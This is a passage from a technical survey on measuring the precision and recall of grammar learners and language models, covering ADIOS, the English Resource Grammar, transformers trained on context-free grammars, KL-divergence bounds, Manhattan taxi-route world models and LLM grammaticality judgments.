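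At that setting ConText had a recall of 0.22 on 15,000 unseen sentences. Fourteen students rated how likely sentences were to occur in speech to a child, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave ConText's sentences an average of 4.99 and real ones 6.12. The ratings were close for utterances of up to six words, but longer ones from ConText were increasingly ungrammatical. The finished grammar still had 169,228 rules for whole sentences, so it remained fairly close to the list it started from.

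ADIOS's recall was 0.50 and ConText's was 0.22, but ConText's figure comes from a single grammar, and Waterfall and colleagues removed every training sentence from its test set. They regard the two programs as comparable on this material. Precision is harder to compare, because an average rating of 4.99 doesn't show the share of acceptable sentences.

Having people judge thousands of sentences after every change to a program is impractical, so Brodsky and colleagues propose a method that needs no judges. They split the corpus into a large and a small part. One model trains on the small part and generates sentences, and they throw out any that occur in either part. The remaining sentences are more likely than average to be bad. The model under test trains on the large part and then scores these sentences along with the real ones from the small part. It should give the real ones higher scores,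 and both models they tested did. The method can rank models, but it doesn't give a precision figure, because some of the remaining sentences are good English that doesn't occur in the corpus.

### A grammar written to reject bad sentences

The English Resource Grammar is a large hand-written grammar designed to exclude bad sentences as well as cover good ones. In *Implementing a theory at scale*, Flickinger (2024) traces it back 30 years to Verbmobil, a speech translation project. Verbmobil used the grammar to produce English as well as parse it, so overgeneration could have led to bad translations.

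Oepen and Flickinger (1998), in *Towards Systematic Grammar Profiling*, ran the grammar on two test suites, which are collections of short sentences that linguists have written and labelled as good or bad. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and gives the share of accepted sentences that are good.

| Test suite | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences accepted | Precision on the suite |
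|---|---|---|---|
| TSNLP | 1,175 of 1,538 (76.4%) | 780 of 2,720 (28.7%) | 60% |
| Hewlett-Packard | 622 of 798 (77.9%) | 96 of 297 (32.3%) | 87% |

The grammar accepted a larger share of the bad sentences in the Hewlett-Packard suite than in TSNLP. Its precision was still much higher on the Hewlett-Packard suite, because that suite has far more good sentences than bad ones and TSNLP has the opposite. Precision on a test suite depends on how many bad sentences the linguists chose to write, so the share of bad sentences accepted is the better measure here. Neither number is comparable with ADIOS's 70%, which was measured on sentences that ADIOS generated itself.

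The overgeneration figure is also sensitive to single mistakes. Of the 780 bad sentences the grammar accepted, about 400 were accepted because of one flaw, which allowed "who" and "that" after a preposition, as in "the road on that she traveled". Excluding noun phrase modification, the category that contains them, lowers the share of bad sentences accepted from 28.7% to about 16%. A score of zero can also mislead, because the grammar rejected every bad sentence about negation, but they all tested the same error, a "not" placed before the verb it should follow.

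Over the preceding year, the grammar's coverage of the grammatical sentences in TSNLP (its recall) had risen from 65.3% to 76.4%, while its acceptance of the ungrammatical ones (its overgeneration) had risen only from 26.6% to 28.7%.

Ordinary text is harder for a grammar to cover than test suites. Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues (2005), in *Beauty and the Beast*, drew 20,000 strings at random from the written part of the British National Corpus. The grammar's dictionary contained every word of only 32% of them. The grammar found an analysis for 57% of those, and the right analysis was among the results for 83% of the strings it analysed. Most failures came from gaps in the grammar, with missing dictionary entries accounting for 41% of the causes and missing constructions for 39%. Only 8% came from strings that the grammar was right to reject.

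One of the gaps was "exercise", which the dictionary listed only with an object, so the grammar could not analyse "Always exercise gently". Baldwin and colleagues generally add each combination separately, rather than letting every verb appear without an object or combine with any particle to cover phrases like "build up". This keeps precision high but makes recall depend on how many combinations they have added. In their view, grammars like theirs typically undergenerate, especially on new words and constructions, while statistical grammars derived from text overgenerate massively.

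*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the grammar covered 82.6% of the *Wall Street Journal* sentences in the Penn Treebank. The paper uses the grammar to rewrite sentences, for example by changing the tense or turning a statement into a question, and finds that it overgenerates slightly. The program generates from the meaning of a real sentence, so it has much less room for error than one that picks rules at random.

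### Scoring only the most probable strings

ADIOS is scored on samples of everything it can generate, but Yang and Piantadosi, in *One model for the learning of language* (2022), score a learner on the few strings it is most likely to produce. Their learner searches for a short program, built from simple operations such as joining two strings or flipping a coin, that would make the observed strings probable. They tested it on 74 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In one, every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's.

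For each candidate program $h$ and set of observed strings $D$, they computed

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_{25}(h) \cap S(D)|}{|S_{25}(h)|},$$

where $S_{25}(h)$ is the set of the program's 25 most probable strings and $S(D)$ is the set of strings in the data. Recall is the share of the 25 most frequent strings in the data that the program produces. They then averaged over the 500 best candidates, giving more weight to the more probable ones. On most of the languages the learner did well, often after fewer than ten examples. For a small English-like grammar they used the top 100 strings instead, and it came close to the target after a few hundred examples. Yang and Piantadosi caution that all of the scores are approximations.

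Kodner, Caplan and Yang object in *Another model not for the learning of language* that this method tests the learner on its own training data and ignores every string outside the 25 most probable. A grammar could overgenerate massively and still get a perfect score. They scored a three-word chain the same way, and it did well on several of the languages, sometimes better than Yang and Piantadosi's learner. The method can also be too harsh. A two-word chain can learn one of the languages perfectly, yet it loses points for producing correct strings outside the 25.

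Piantadosi and Yang's *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022) answers that Kodner and colleagues tested the chain only on finite-state languages, which such chains can represent, so a high score there is correct. On languages that need infinitely many states, the chain scores low under the same method. This answers the comparison with the chain well, but it does not settle the case of a grammar that makes its mistakes on less probable strings.

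How much that case matters depends on the language. Suppose each string in a language is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, and the generator stops after each pair with probability 1/3. The 25 most probable strings then carry 99.996% of the probability. A program that generates those strings with the right probabilities has a weighted precision of almost exactly 1, even if every longer string it produces is wrong. Its precision could still be zero in the limit if every distinct string counts equally.

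The English-like grammar spreads its probability over many more strings, so the top 100 cover less of it. In Yang and Piantadosi's analysis, the leading candidate programs after 200 examples often agreed on the common strings but assigned different probabilities to rare ones that had not appeared in the data.

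## Transformers trained on artificial grammars

Solan and colleagues tested ADIOS against a teacher grammar so that a program could do all the scoring. The same method works for transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on strings from grammars they designed, so they also knew the true probability of every string, which nobody knows for English.

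### The grammars

The grammars are context-free, so each rule replaces a single symbol with a sequence of others, and this continues until only final symbols remain. The hardest grammars have seven levels, with one root symbol at the top and three possible symbols at each level below. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so after six rounds the string has between 64 and 729 symbols, all of them 1, 2 or 3.

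Because there are so few symbols, a short stretch of a string rarely shows which symbols produced it. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the symbol 8 can become "1 2", and 9 can become "1 2 1" or "1 1". The stretch "1 2 1 1" could therefore be an 8 followed by a 9, or a 9 followed by the beginning of something else, and it may take a distant part of the string to tell which. To check a string, a program works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones until it reaches the root. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that a person given the rules would need scratch paper and perhaps half an hour to do this.

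They call the five hard grammars, from easiest to hardest, cfg3b, cfg3i, cfg3h, cfg3g and cfg3f. The grammars differ mainly in the number of rules for each symbol, which rises from two in cfg3b to three or four in cfg3f. By their estimate, cfg3f generates more than $10^{80}$ strings, out of more than $10^{140}$ possible sequences of similar length, so a random sequence is almost certain to be ungrammatical.

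Their standard model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. It trained on 4.9 billion symbols, all from newly generated strings. The languages are so large that a test string almost certainly did not appear in training.

### Accuracy and positional encoding

Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy in two ways. In free generation, the model writes strings without a prompt, and the score is the share that the grammar accepts, which is the weighted precision defined earlier. In completion, the model receives the first 50 symbols of a new string from the grammar and has to finish it correctly.

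Accuracy depended heavily on how the model represents position. A transformer processes each symbol by taking a weighted average of information from the symbols before it, a step called attention, and it also needs information about their positions. The original GPT-2 uses an absolute encoding, which labels each symbol with its place in the input. A relative encoding uses the distance between two symbols instead. A rotary encoding has much the same effect, and works by rotating each symbol's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position.

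Allen-Zhu and Li report results for a variant of cfg3i in which each final symbol stands for a class of words, as "noun" does in a grammar of English. The table shows the hardest version, which has 90 words and overlapping classes. Each percentage is based on 2,000 generated strings.

| Model | Free generation, words equally frequent | Completion, words equally frequent | Free generation, unequal frequencies | Completion, unequal frequencies |
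|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | 72.7% | 70.4% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Relative encoding | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Rotary encoding | 96.4% | 95.9% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| Attention based on distance alone | 90.1% | 91.3% | 82.6% | 83.6% |

If the classes don't overlap, the absolute encoding also does well, at 98% or better. Its weakness on harder material may come partly from the training set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li joined the strings end to end and cut the result at random into windows of 512 symbols, so a symbol's position in the window is a poor guide to its position in the string. They trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gaps is due to chance. The gap of about 25 points between the absolute and relative encodings on equally frequent words is probably too large to be due to chance.

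On the original hard grammars, the model with the absolute encoding did worse than a deliberately weakened model that takes equal averages over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols, whatever those symbols are. The success of this simple averaging led Allen-Zhu to add "Canon layers" to transformers in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. These layers mix each symbol's representation with those of its neighbours.

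### From KL divergence to precision

A model's KL divergence from the grammar puts a floor under its precision. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár derives this in a short note, *PCFG vs LLM*. Let $P$ be the grammar's distribution over strings, $Q$ the model's, and $q$ the probability that the model produces a grammatical string. Now take only the model's grammatical strings and scale their probabilities up so that they add up to 1. Call the result $Q_{\mathcal{G}}$. Every grammatical string then has the probability $Q(x) = q\,Q_{\mathcal{G}}(x)$, and

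$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{q\,Q_{\mathcal{G}}(x)} = -\log q + D(P\,\|\,Q_{\mathcal{G}}).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $-\log q$ can't exceed the left-hand side. Therefore

$$q \geq \exp(-D(P\,\|\,Q)).$$

The equation splits the divergence into a penalty for producing bad strings, $-\log q$, and a penalty for producing good strings in the wrong proportions. With the two distributions in this order, the divergence mainly penalizes low recall, but because of the first term, a very low divergence also guarantees high precision.

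Huszár's example is the language of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. The grammar stops with probability 0.2 after each pair and otherwise adds another, so "ab" has probability 0.2, "aabb" has 0.16 and "aaabbb" has 0.128. Suppose a model matches these proportions exactly but puts 5% of its probability on strings outside the language, such as "aab". Its divergence is $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.051 nats, and the bound equals its true precision, 0.95.

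The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A second model produces only good strings, so its precision is 1, but it stops with probability 0.5 after each pair, which makes its strings too short on average. Its divergence is 0.96 nats, entirely because it produces good strings in the wrong proportions, and the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.38.

### Why length matters

Allen-Zhu and Li report KL divergence as an average per symbol, but the bound applies to whole strings, so their figures must be multiplied by the string's length. For the absolute encoding on cfg3f, the per-symbol figure is 0.00455, which would give a precision of at least 0.995 if used directly in the bound. The example string they print has about 354 symbols. At that length, the divergence is 1.6 nats, and the bound gives a precision of at least 0.20.

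That example is longer than most strings from cfg3f, so the next table uses the median length of each grammar's strings, plus one for the end marker. The floors are approximate and assume natural logarithms.

| Grammar | Median length | KL per symbol, absolute | KL per symbol, relative | Precision floor, absolute | Precision floor, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 278 | 0.00008 | 0.00011 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
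| cfg3i | 307 | 0.00024 | 0.00014 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| cfg3h | 238 | 0.00078 | 0.00023 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| cfg3g | 258 | 0.00450 | 0.00034 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| cfg3f | 247 | 0.00455 | 0.00043 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

On cfg3f, the lower bound on precision is 0.86 for the model with rotary encoding and 0.76 for the weakened model with fixed averages. The low bounds for the model with absolute encoding don't prove that its precision was low, but Allen-Zhu and Li also found that it had not learned cfg3g and cfg3f well.

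Results on an easier grammar give some idea of how loose the bound is in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li derived one from the Penn Treebank, with word categories such as "plural noun" as its terminal symbols and an average string length of 28. A transformer with only 135,000 parameters reached about 95% accuracy with a per-symbol divergence below 0.01, which guarantees only about 75% accuracy. One with 1.3 million parameters reached 99% with a divergence of around 0.001, which guarantees about 97%. A string counts as correct if the derived grammar accepts it, but treebank grammars also accept bad English, as Manning and Carpenter noticed, so a perfect learner would reproduce that too. Allen-Zhu and Li also dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, which removed rare constructions from the language before training.

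For natural language and real program code, researchers can measure only the model's average log loss on real text, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the text. The bound is still valid with log loss in place of the divergence, but it is too weak to be useful. The Treebank grammar's entropy is about 60 bits per string, so even a perfect model would get a guaranteed precision of only about $2^{-60}$, or $10^{-18}$.

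*Unraveling Syntax* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of a model trained on a context-free grammar decomposes linearly over the grammar's subgrammars, the smaller grammars inside it. In principle, this could show which constructions are responsible for a model's loss.

### Estimating diversity

A model that has memorized a small set of strings, like Model B, could have high precision, so Allen-Zhu and Li also measured diversity as a stand-in for recall. They first estimated it using entropy. A source that produces $N$ strings equally often has an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of strings. The true entropy of cfg3f is 268 bits. The model with relative encoding had 270, the rotary one 272 and the absolute one 275. On cfg3b every model matched the grammar's 169 bits.

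These figures rule out memorization of a small set, but they are a weak measure of recall. A model that left out half of a set of equally likely strings would lose only one bit of entropy, and several of the models' entropies differ from the grammars' by more than that. Entropy also rises when a model makes errors. Model A, which produces all 1,000 strings of the toy language, has an entropy of 10 bits, compared with 2 bits for the speakers. The seven extra bits of the absolute encoding on cfg3f are therefore more likely to come from errors than from better coverage.

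Their other estimate relies on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is about a 51% chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. Conversely, if a large sample from an unknown set contains no repeats, the set is probably large.

Allen-Zhu and Li used 20,000 strings, which form about 200 million pairs. If a model could produce only 10 million equally likely strings, the expected number of repeats would be about 20, and the chance of seeing none would be around two in a billion. With 200 million strings, the expected number is one, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. A sample without repeats rules out, with 95% confidence, a model with fewer than about 67 million strings. Unequal probabilities make repeats more likely, which strengthens the conclusion. Allen-Zhu and Li put the lower limit at $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million,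 which is right as an order of magnitude but higher than the sample can support.

Comparing whole strings would be too easy a test, because a model could produce different strings by reusing one underlying structure and varying only the last step. They therefore parsed the model's valid outputs and also looked for repeats among the intermediate sequences. Starting from the root of cfg3f, they found no sign that the model was limited to a small set of structures, even at the fifth of the seven levels. There are more different structures than the model has parameters, so it can't have stored them all. But 400 million is a tiny fraction of $10^{80}$, and the birthday paradox can't show whether the model covers most of the language.

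The KL divergence gives a better lower bound on recall. When $\lambda = 1$, the two formulas of Verine and colleagues both reduce to $\sum_x \min(P(x), Q(x))$, the overlap between the model's and the grammar's distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, this overlap is at least $1 - \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. For the relative encoding on cfg3f, the divergence is about 0.11 nats per string, so the overlap is at least 0.77. For the absolute encoding, the overlap is at least 0.25.

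### Errors in the training data

Real text contains mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on strings with errors. To test each model, they randomly replaced about 15% of the symbols in a 50-symbol opening and counted how often the model's continuation would have been correct after the original opening. For models trained only on clean strings, this was about 30% of the time. Training on strings with errors raised the figure to 79%, 82% or 60%, depending on the type of error, and errors in only a tenth of the training strings were enough. Those scores require a sampling method that strongly favours the most likely symbols.

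Training on faulty strings made the models more robust but less precise in ordinary sampling. When generating from scratch, they produced faulty strings about as often as these had appeared in training. A model trained with errors in a tenth of its strings therefore has a precision of about 0.9, although it learned the grammar well enough to continue clean openings correctly most of the time. Low precision can thus result from reproducing the training data faithfully, in which case further training on the same data would not correct it.

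### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Allen-Zhu and Li also found signs of the grammar inside their models. A linear formula applied to a model's internal representation of a cfg3f string identified which second-level symbol each position came from with 93.5% accuracy for the relative encoding, compared with 68.6% for an untrained network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows, using languages that a finite-state machine can describe, that a model can produce this kind of evidence and still have serious gaps.

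They begin with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. But its chance of making all 7,000 moves without choosing a full column is about one in 94 billion. A next-move score close to 1 is therefore almost no evidence of high precision over whole games.

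Vafa and colleagues' main experiment uses the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string gives a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The state of the machine is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and a direction is legal if a street leads that way. They trained transformers on three collections of routes between real pick-up and drop-off points: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random wandering.

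The models did very well on the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. To test whether the models had learned the map, Vafa and colleagues compared the continuations that a model allows after different openings. They counted a continuation as allowed if each step had a probability above 0.01. Because the cut-off applies to each step and not to the whole string, it doesn't exclude a route just for being long.

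Their compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should allow the same ones after each. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

The distinction test takes two different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. If a taxi can go north from one corner but not from another, "north" is such a continuation. If both corners allow the same turns, telling them apart may take several steps. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model allows from the first state and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really separate the two states.

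| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two models' distinction scores may be a little unfair. A model trained on shortest paths can reasonably give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 0.01, but the test compares the model with every legal turn on the map. The third model's compression score is harder to excuse, because that model trained on 91 million random routes with all kinds of turns. It could tell almost any two states apart, yet half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

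Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. The map from the model trained on random walks had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were more systematic than random errors.

The gaps mattered when a route was disrupted. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's chosen turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed 51% of its routes when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

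Weighted precision does not detect this weakness because it averages over the routes the model tends to choose, so a model can score 0.99 by staying on familiar roads. Detours take it to places that are equally legal but that it would rarely reach by itself.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on randomly generated games both predicted legal moves well, but only the one trained on random games also did well on compression and distinction. Large language models also did poorly on these measures when tested on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

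### Program code and proofs

Program code is the most widely used language that a machine can check. Huszár points out that the grammar of a programming language is largely context-free, so a parser can measure how often a model's code is syntactically correct. Recall is harder to measure, since nobody can list all the programs that people might want. He also suggests that a model's unprompted output may understate what it can do. If "aaaaabbbbb" were missing from the training strings, a model might give it almost no probability but still complete the prompt "aaaaabb" correctly. He proposed experiments to test this conjecture.

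Mathematical proof offers a stricter check, because a proof checker can reject every invalid statement. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) analyses a generator with access to such a checker. Some valid statements are also valuable, but the generator has to infer which ones from a literature that records only some of them. Its precision can be 1 when all valid statements count as correct but very low when only valuable ones do, because most of its output may be true statements that no mathematician would care about. Recall is the share of the valuable statements that it eventually produces, and according to the paper's subtitle, some trivia is provably necessary to generate valuable mathematics.

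## Can a large language model tell which sentences are wrong?

So far the models have produced sentences, and a grammar, a map or a panel of speakers has judged them. A language model can also judge sentences. A tester gives it a mixture of good and bad sentences and records which ones it accepts. Recall is then the share of the good sentences that it accepts, and precision is the share of the accepted sentences that are good.

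### Asking the model

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 era (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the first ChatGPT) on 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each. One phenomenon was centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The key that the guard who the museum had hired lost was under the mat." That sentence is hard to follow but grammatical. Without "lost" it is ungrammatical, though many readers don't notice. Other phenomena included the order of adjectives and words like "ever", which usually need a negation earlier in the sentence.

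Each model received each sentence ten times, in random order, with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" About 57% of the 800 answers per model were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper reports how often each model was right and how often it answered "yes", and these two figures are enough to work out precision and recall. Let $a$ be the share of good sentences that a model accepts and $b$ the share of bad ones. Half of the sentences are good, so

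$$\text{yes-rate} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}.$$

Adding the two equations gives $a = \text{yes-rate} + \text{accuracy} - 0.5$, and subtracting them gives $b = \text{yes-rate} - \text{accuracy} + 0.5$. Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time, so $a$ is 0.947 and $b$ is 0.835. Given 100 good and 100 bad sentences, it would accept about 95 good ones and 84 bad ones, so its precision is 95/179, or 0.53.

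| Judge | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Recall | Bad sentences accepted | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A judge that always says "yes" gets a better $F_1$ than two of the three models, so $F_1$ is a poor summary of a test like this. The models differ mainly in how readily they say "yes". Dentella and colleagues checked this with d′, a measure from psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer. They found no difference between the three models, which all did slightly better than chance.

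When asked about the same sentence repeatedly, the models also changed their answer roughly one time in five. Taking each model's more frequent answer made the bias worse. Text-davinci-003 then accepted every good sentence, but also more of the bad ones. Eighty native speakers did about as well as the models on good sentences and far better on bad ones. The models were above chance on bad sentences for only one phenomenon, agreement errors such as "the key to the cabinets are".

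Dentella and colleagues conclude that models which can't recognise ungrammatical sentences will also overgenerate, but that doesn't follow from these numbers. They acknowledge that the models' own writing is largely grammatical. The two kinds of precision also concern different sentences. A model's precision as a judge depends on which bad sentences the linguists chose, as with the test suites for the English Resource Grammar, and the model would hardly ever produce many of them itself.

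### Comparing two sentences

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected to the method because a model might have learned the rules of English without having learned what "grammatically correct" means, just as a speaker can follow a rule without being able to describe it. They wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, identical except for the grammatical feature in question, and checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, on which people also did slightly worse than chance (47.1%). The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it (a correlation of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003).

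They also objected that some of the labels were doubtful. For example, 43% of the participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the test counts as bad. Their other objection was that the people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 still scored near chance, however, so the wording of the question explains its bias but not its inability to tell good sentences from bad. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people.

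Researchers had been testing models on minimal pairs for years by then. A widely used collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of about 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories. A program built the pairs by filling templates with words, so some of the sentences are grammatical but odd. In one pair, the good sentence is "The cats licked themselves" and the bad one is "The cats licked itself". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the good sentence the higher probability.

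BLiMP scores vary a lot between categories. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log probability per token. The models got 98–99% of the pairs right on agreement between pronouns like "themselves" and their antecedents, and 91–93% on agreement between determiners and nouns. They got only 64–72% on island effects, which are restrictions on where a question word can come from ("What did she laugh because he bought?" breaks one). Overall they scored 75–80%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

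Suppose a judge accepts the more probable sentence of each pair and rejects the other. Every time it rejects a good sentence it accepts a bad one, so its precision and recall are both equal to its score. A score of 78% means a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.78. But the test gives this judge information that Dentella's participants didn't have, namely that exactly one sentence in each pair is good. The judge also can't be biased towards "yes", because it can't accept both sentences.

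### Why no cut-off works

Leivada, Günther and Dentella made a similar point in a published reply. They argued that people can judge a sentence by itself, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. If probability reflects grammaticality, there should be a cut-off with most good sentences above it and most bad ones below. The best possible cut-off in the probabilities that Hu and colleagues had collected classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as asking the models.

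In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues accept that no good cut-off exists and explain why this is to be expected. As in their moon example, a string's probability depends on its message $m$ and on whether the speaker words it correctly ($g = 1$) or with a mistake ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

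$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

They assume that each message has only one correct wording, that mistakes happen with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and that there are $K$ different mistakes to make at each step. If a bad sentence is one mistake away from a good one and has no other likely source, then roughly

$$P(\text{good sentence}) \approx P(m), \qquad P(\text{bad sentence}) \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m).$$

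Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so $P(m)$ cancels and the good sentence is more probable by a factor of $K/\varepsilon$. Sentences from different pairs have different messages, so their message probabilities don't cancel.

Suppose speakers make a mistake in one sentence out of 100, and there are 100 equally likely mistakes, so that a good sentence is about 10,000 times as probable as any one bad version of it. If the good version of a common message has a probability of $10^{-8}$, a bad version has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. For a rare message, the probabilities might be $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-18}$. The good version of each message is more probable than the bad one, but the bad version of the common message is 100 times as probable as the good version of the rare one.

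| Cut-off | Sentences accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | good common | 1 | 0.5 |
| $10^{-13}$ | good common, bad common | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $10^{-16}$ | good common, bad common, good rare | 0.67 | 1 |

No probability cut-off gets both precision and recall to 1. Rare words lower a sentence's probability, just as an unusual message does. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", although only the second is correct, because "he" is more common than "Cordelia". Longer sentences also tend to be less probable, so a short sentence with a common agreement mistake will usually be more probable than a long, correct one. Dividing the log probability by the number of words or correcting for word frequency helps a little, but the scores of correct and incorrect sentences still overlap heavily.

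That overlap was the third of three predictions that Hu and colleagues derived from their account. They tested the predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. The first was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, and less strongly when the sentences differ more in meaning. The results largely matched this prediction, but the test is weak because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any model, even one that had learned no grammar.

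The second, more informative prediction is that when two sentences match in meaning, the gap between their probabilities correlates with the gap between people's ratings of them. This held in both English and Chinese. In English, the correlation was also stronger for pairs closer in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data, with only 213 pairs, showed no clear pattern.

The rule that a good sentence gets a higher probability than its bad partner therefore depends on the two having nearly the same meaning. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, show that the rule can fail when the meanings differ. They started from 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "cold beer" (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears"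 (odd but possible) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). If low probability were a sign of bad grammar, "water cold" would cause the largest drop in probability. In all eight models they tested, which included Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, the nonsensical endings caused a larger drop than the ungrammatical ones. The odd endings caused about as large a drop as the ungrammatical ones.

This confirms that a drop in probability doesn't by itself show that a sentence is ungrammatical. It is weaker evidence against using minimal pairs, because "cold water" and "cold laptops" convey different messages, and the account of Hu and colleagues also predicts a large drop there. The test also includes only one kind of grammatical error, a reversed adjective and noun. That error keeps the words of the original sentence, whereas "laptops" is a new and very unlikely word.

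Probability isn't a reliable guide to whether a sentence makes sense either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports that models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 sometimes gave an impossible event a higher probability than an unlikely one. For example, they gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", presumably because brakes have more to do with cars.

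### Reading the internal states

A model's probabilities mix grammar with everything else that makes a sentence likely, but its internal state might represent grammar separately. In a neural model, this state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each word and uses to calculate the probabilities of the next word. Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on these states. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability that the sentence is good.

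Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the linguists' sentences for testing, so they trained the probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and a damaged copy of each. They made the damaged copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his, Nelly?" The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's state at the last token. They then tested it on BLiMP and two other English collections, CoLA and SyntaxGym. The table gives the range of results over the six models, including the margins of error.

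| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, share of pairs right | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, sentences unpaired | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, sentences unpaired | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, sentences unpaired | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

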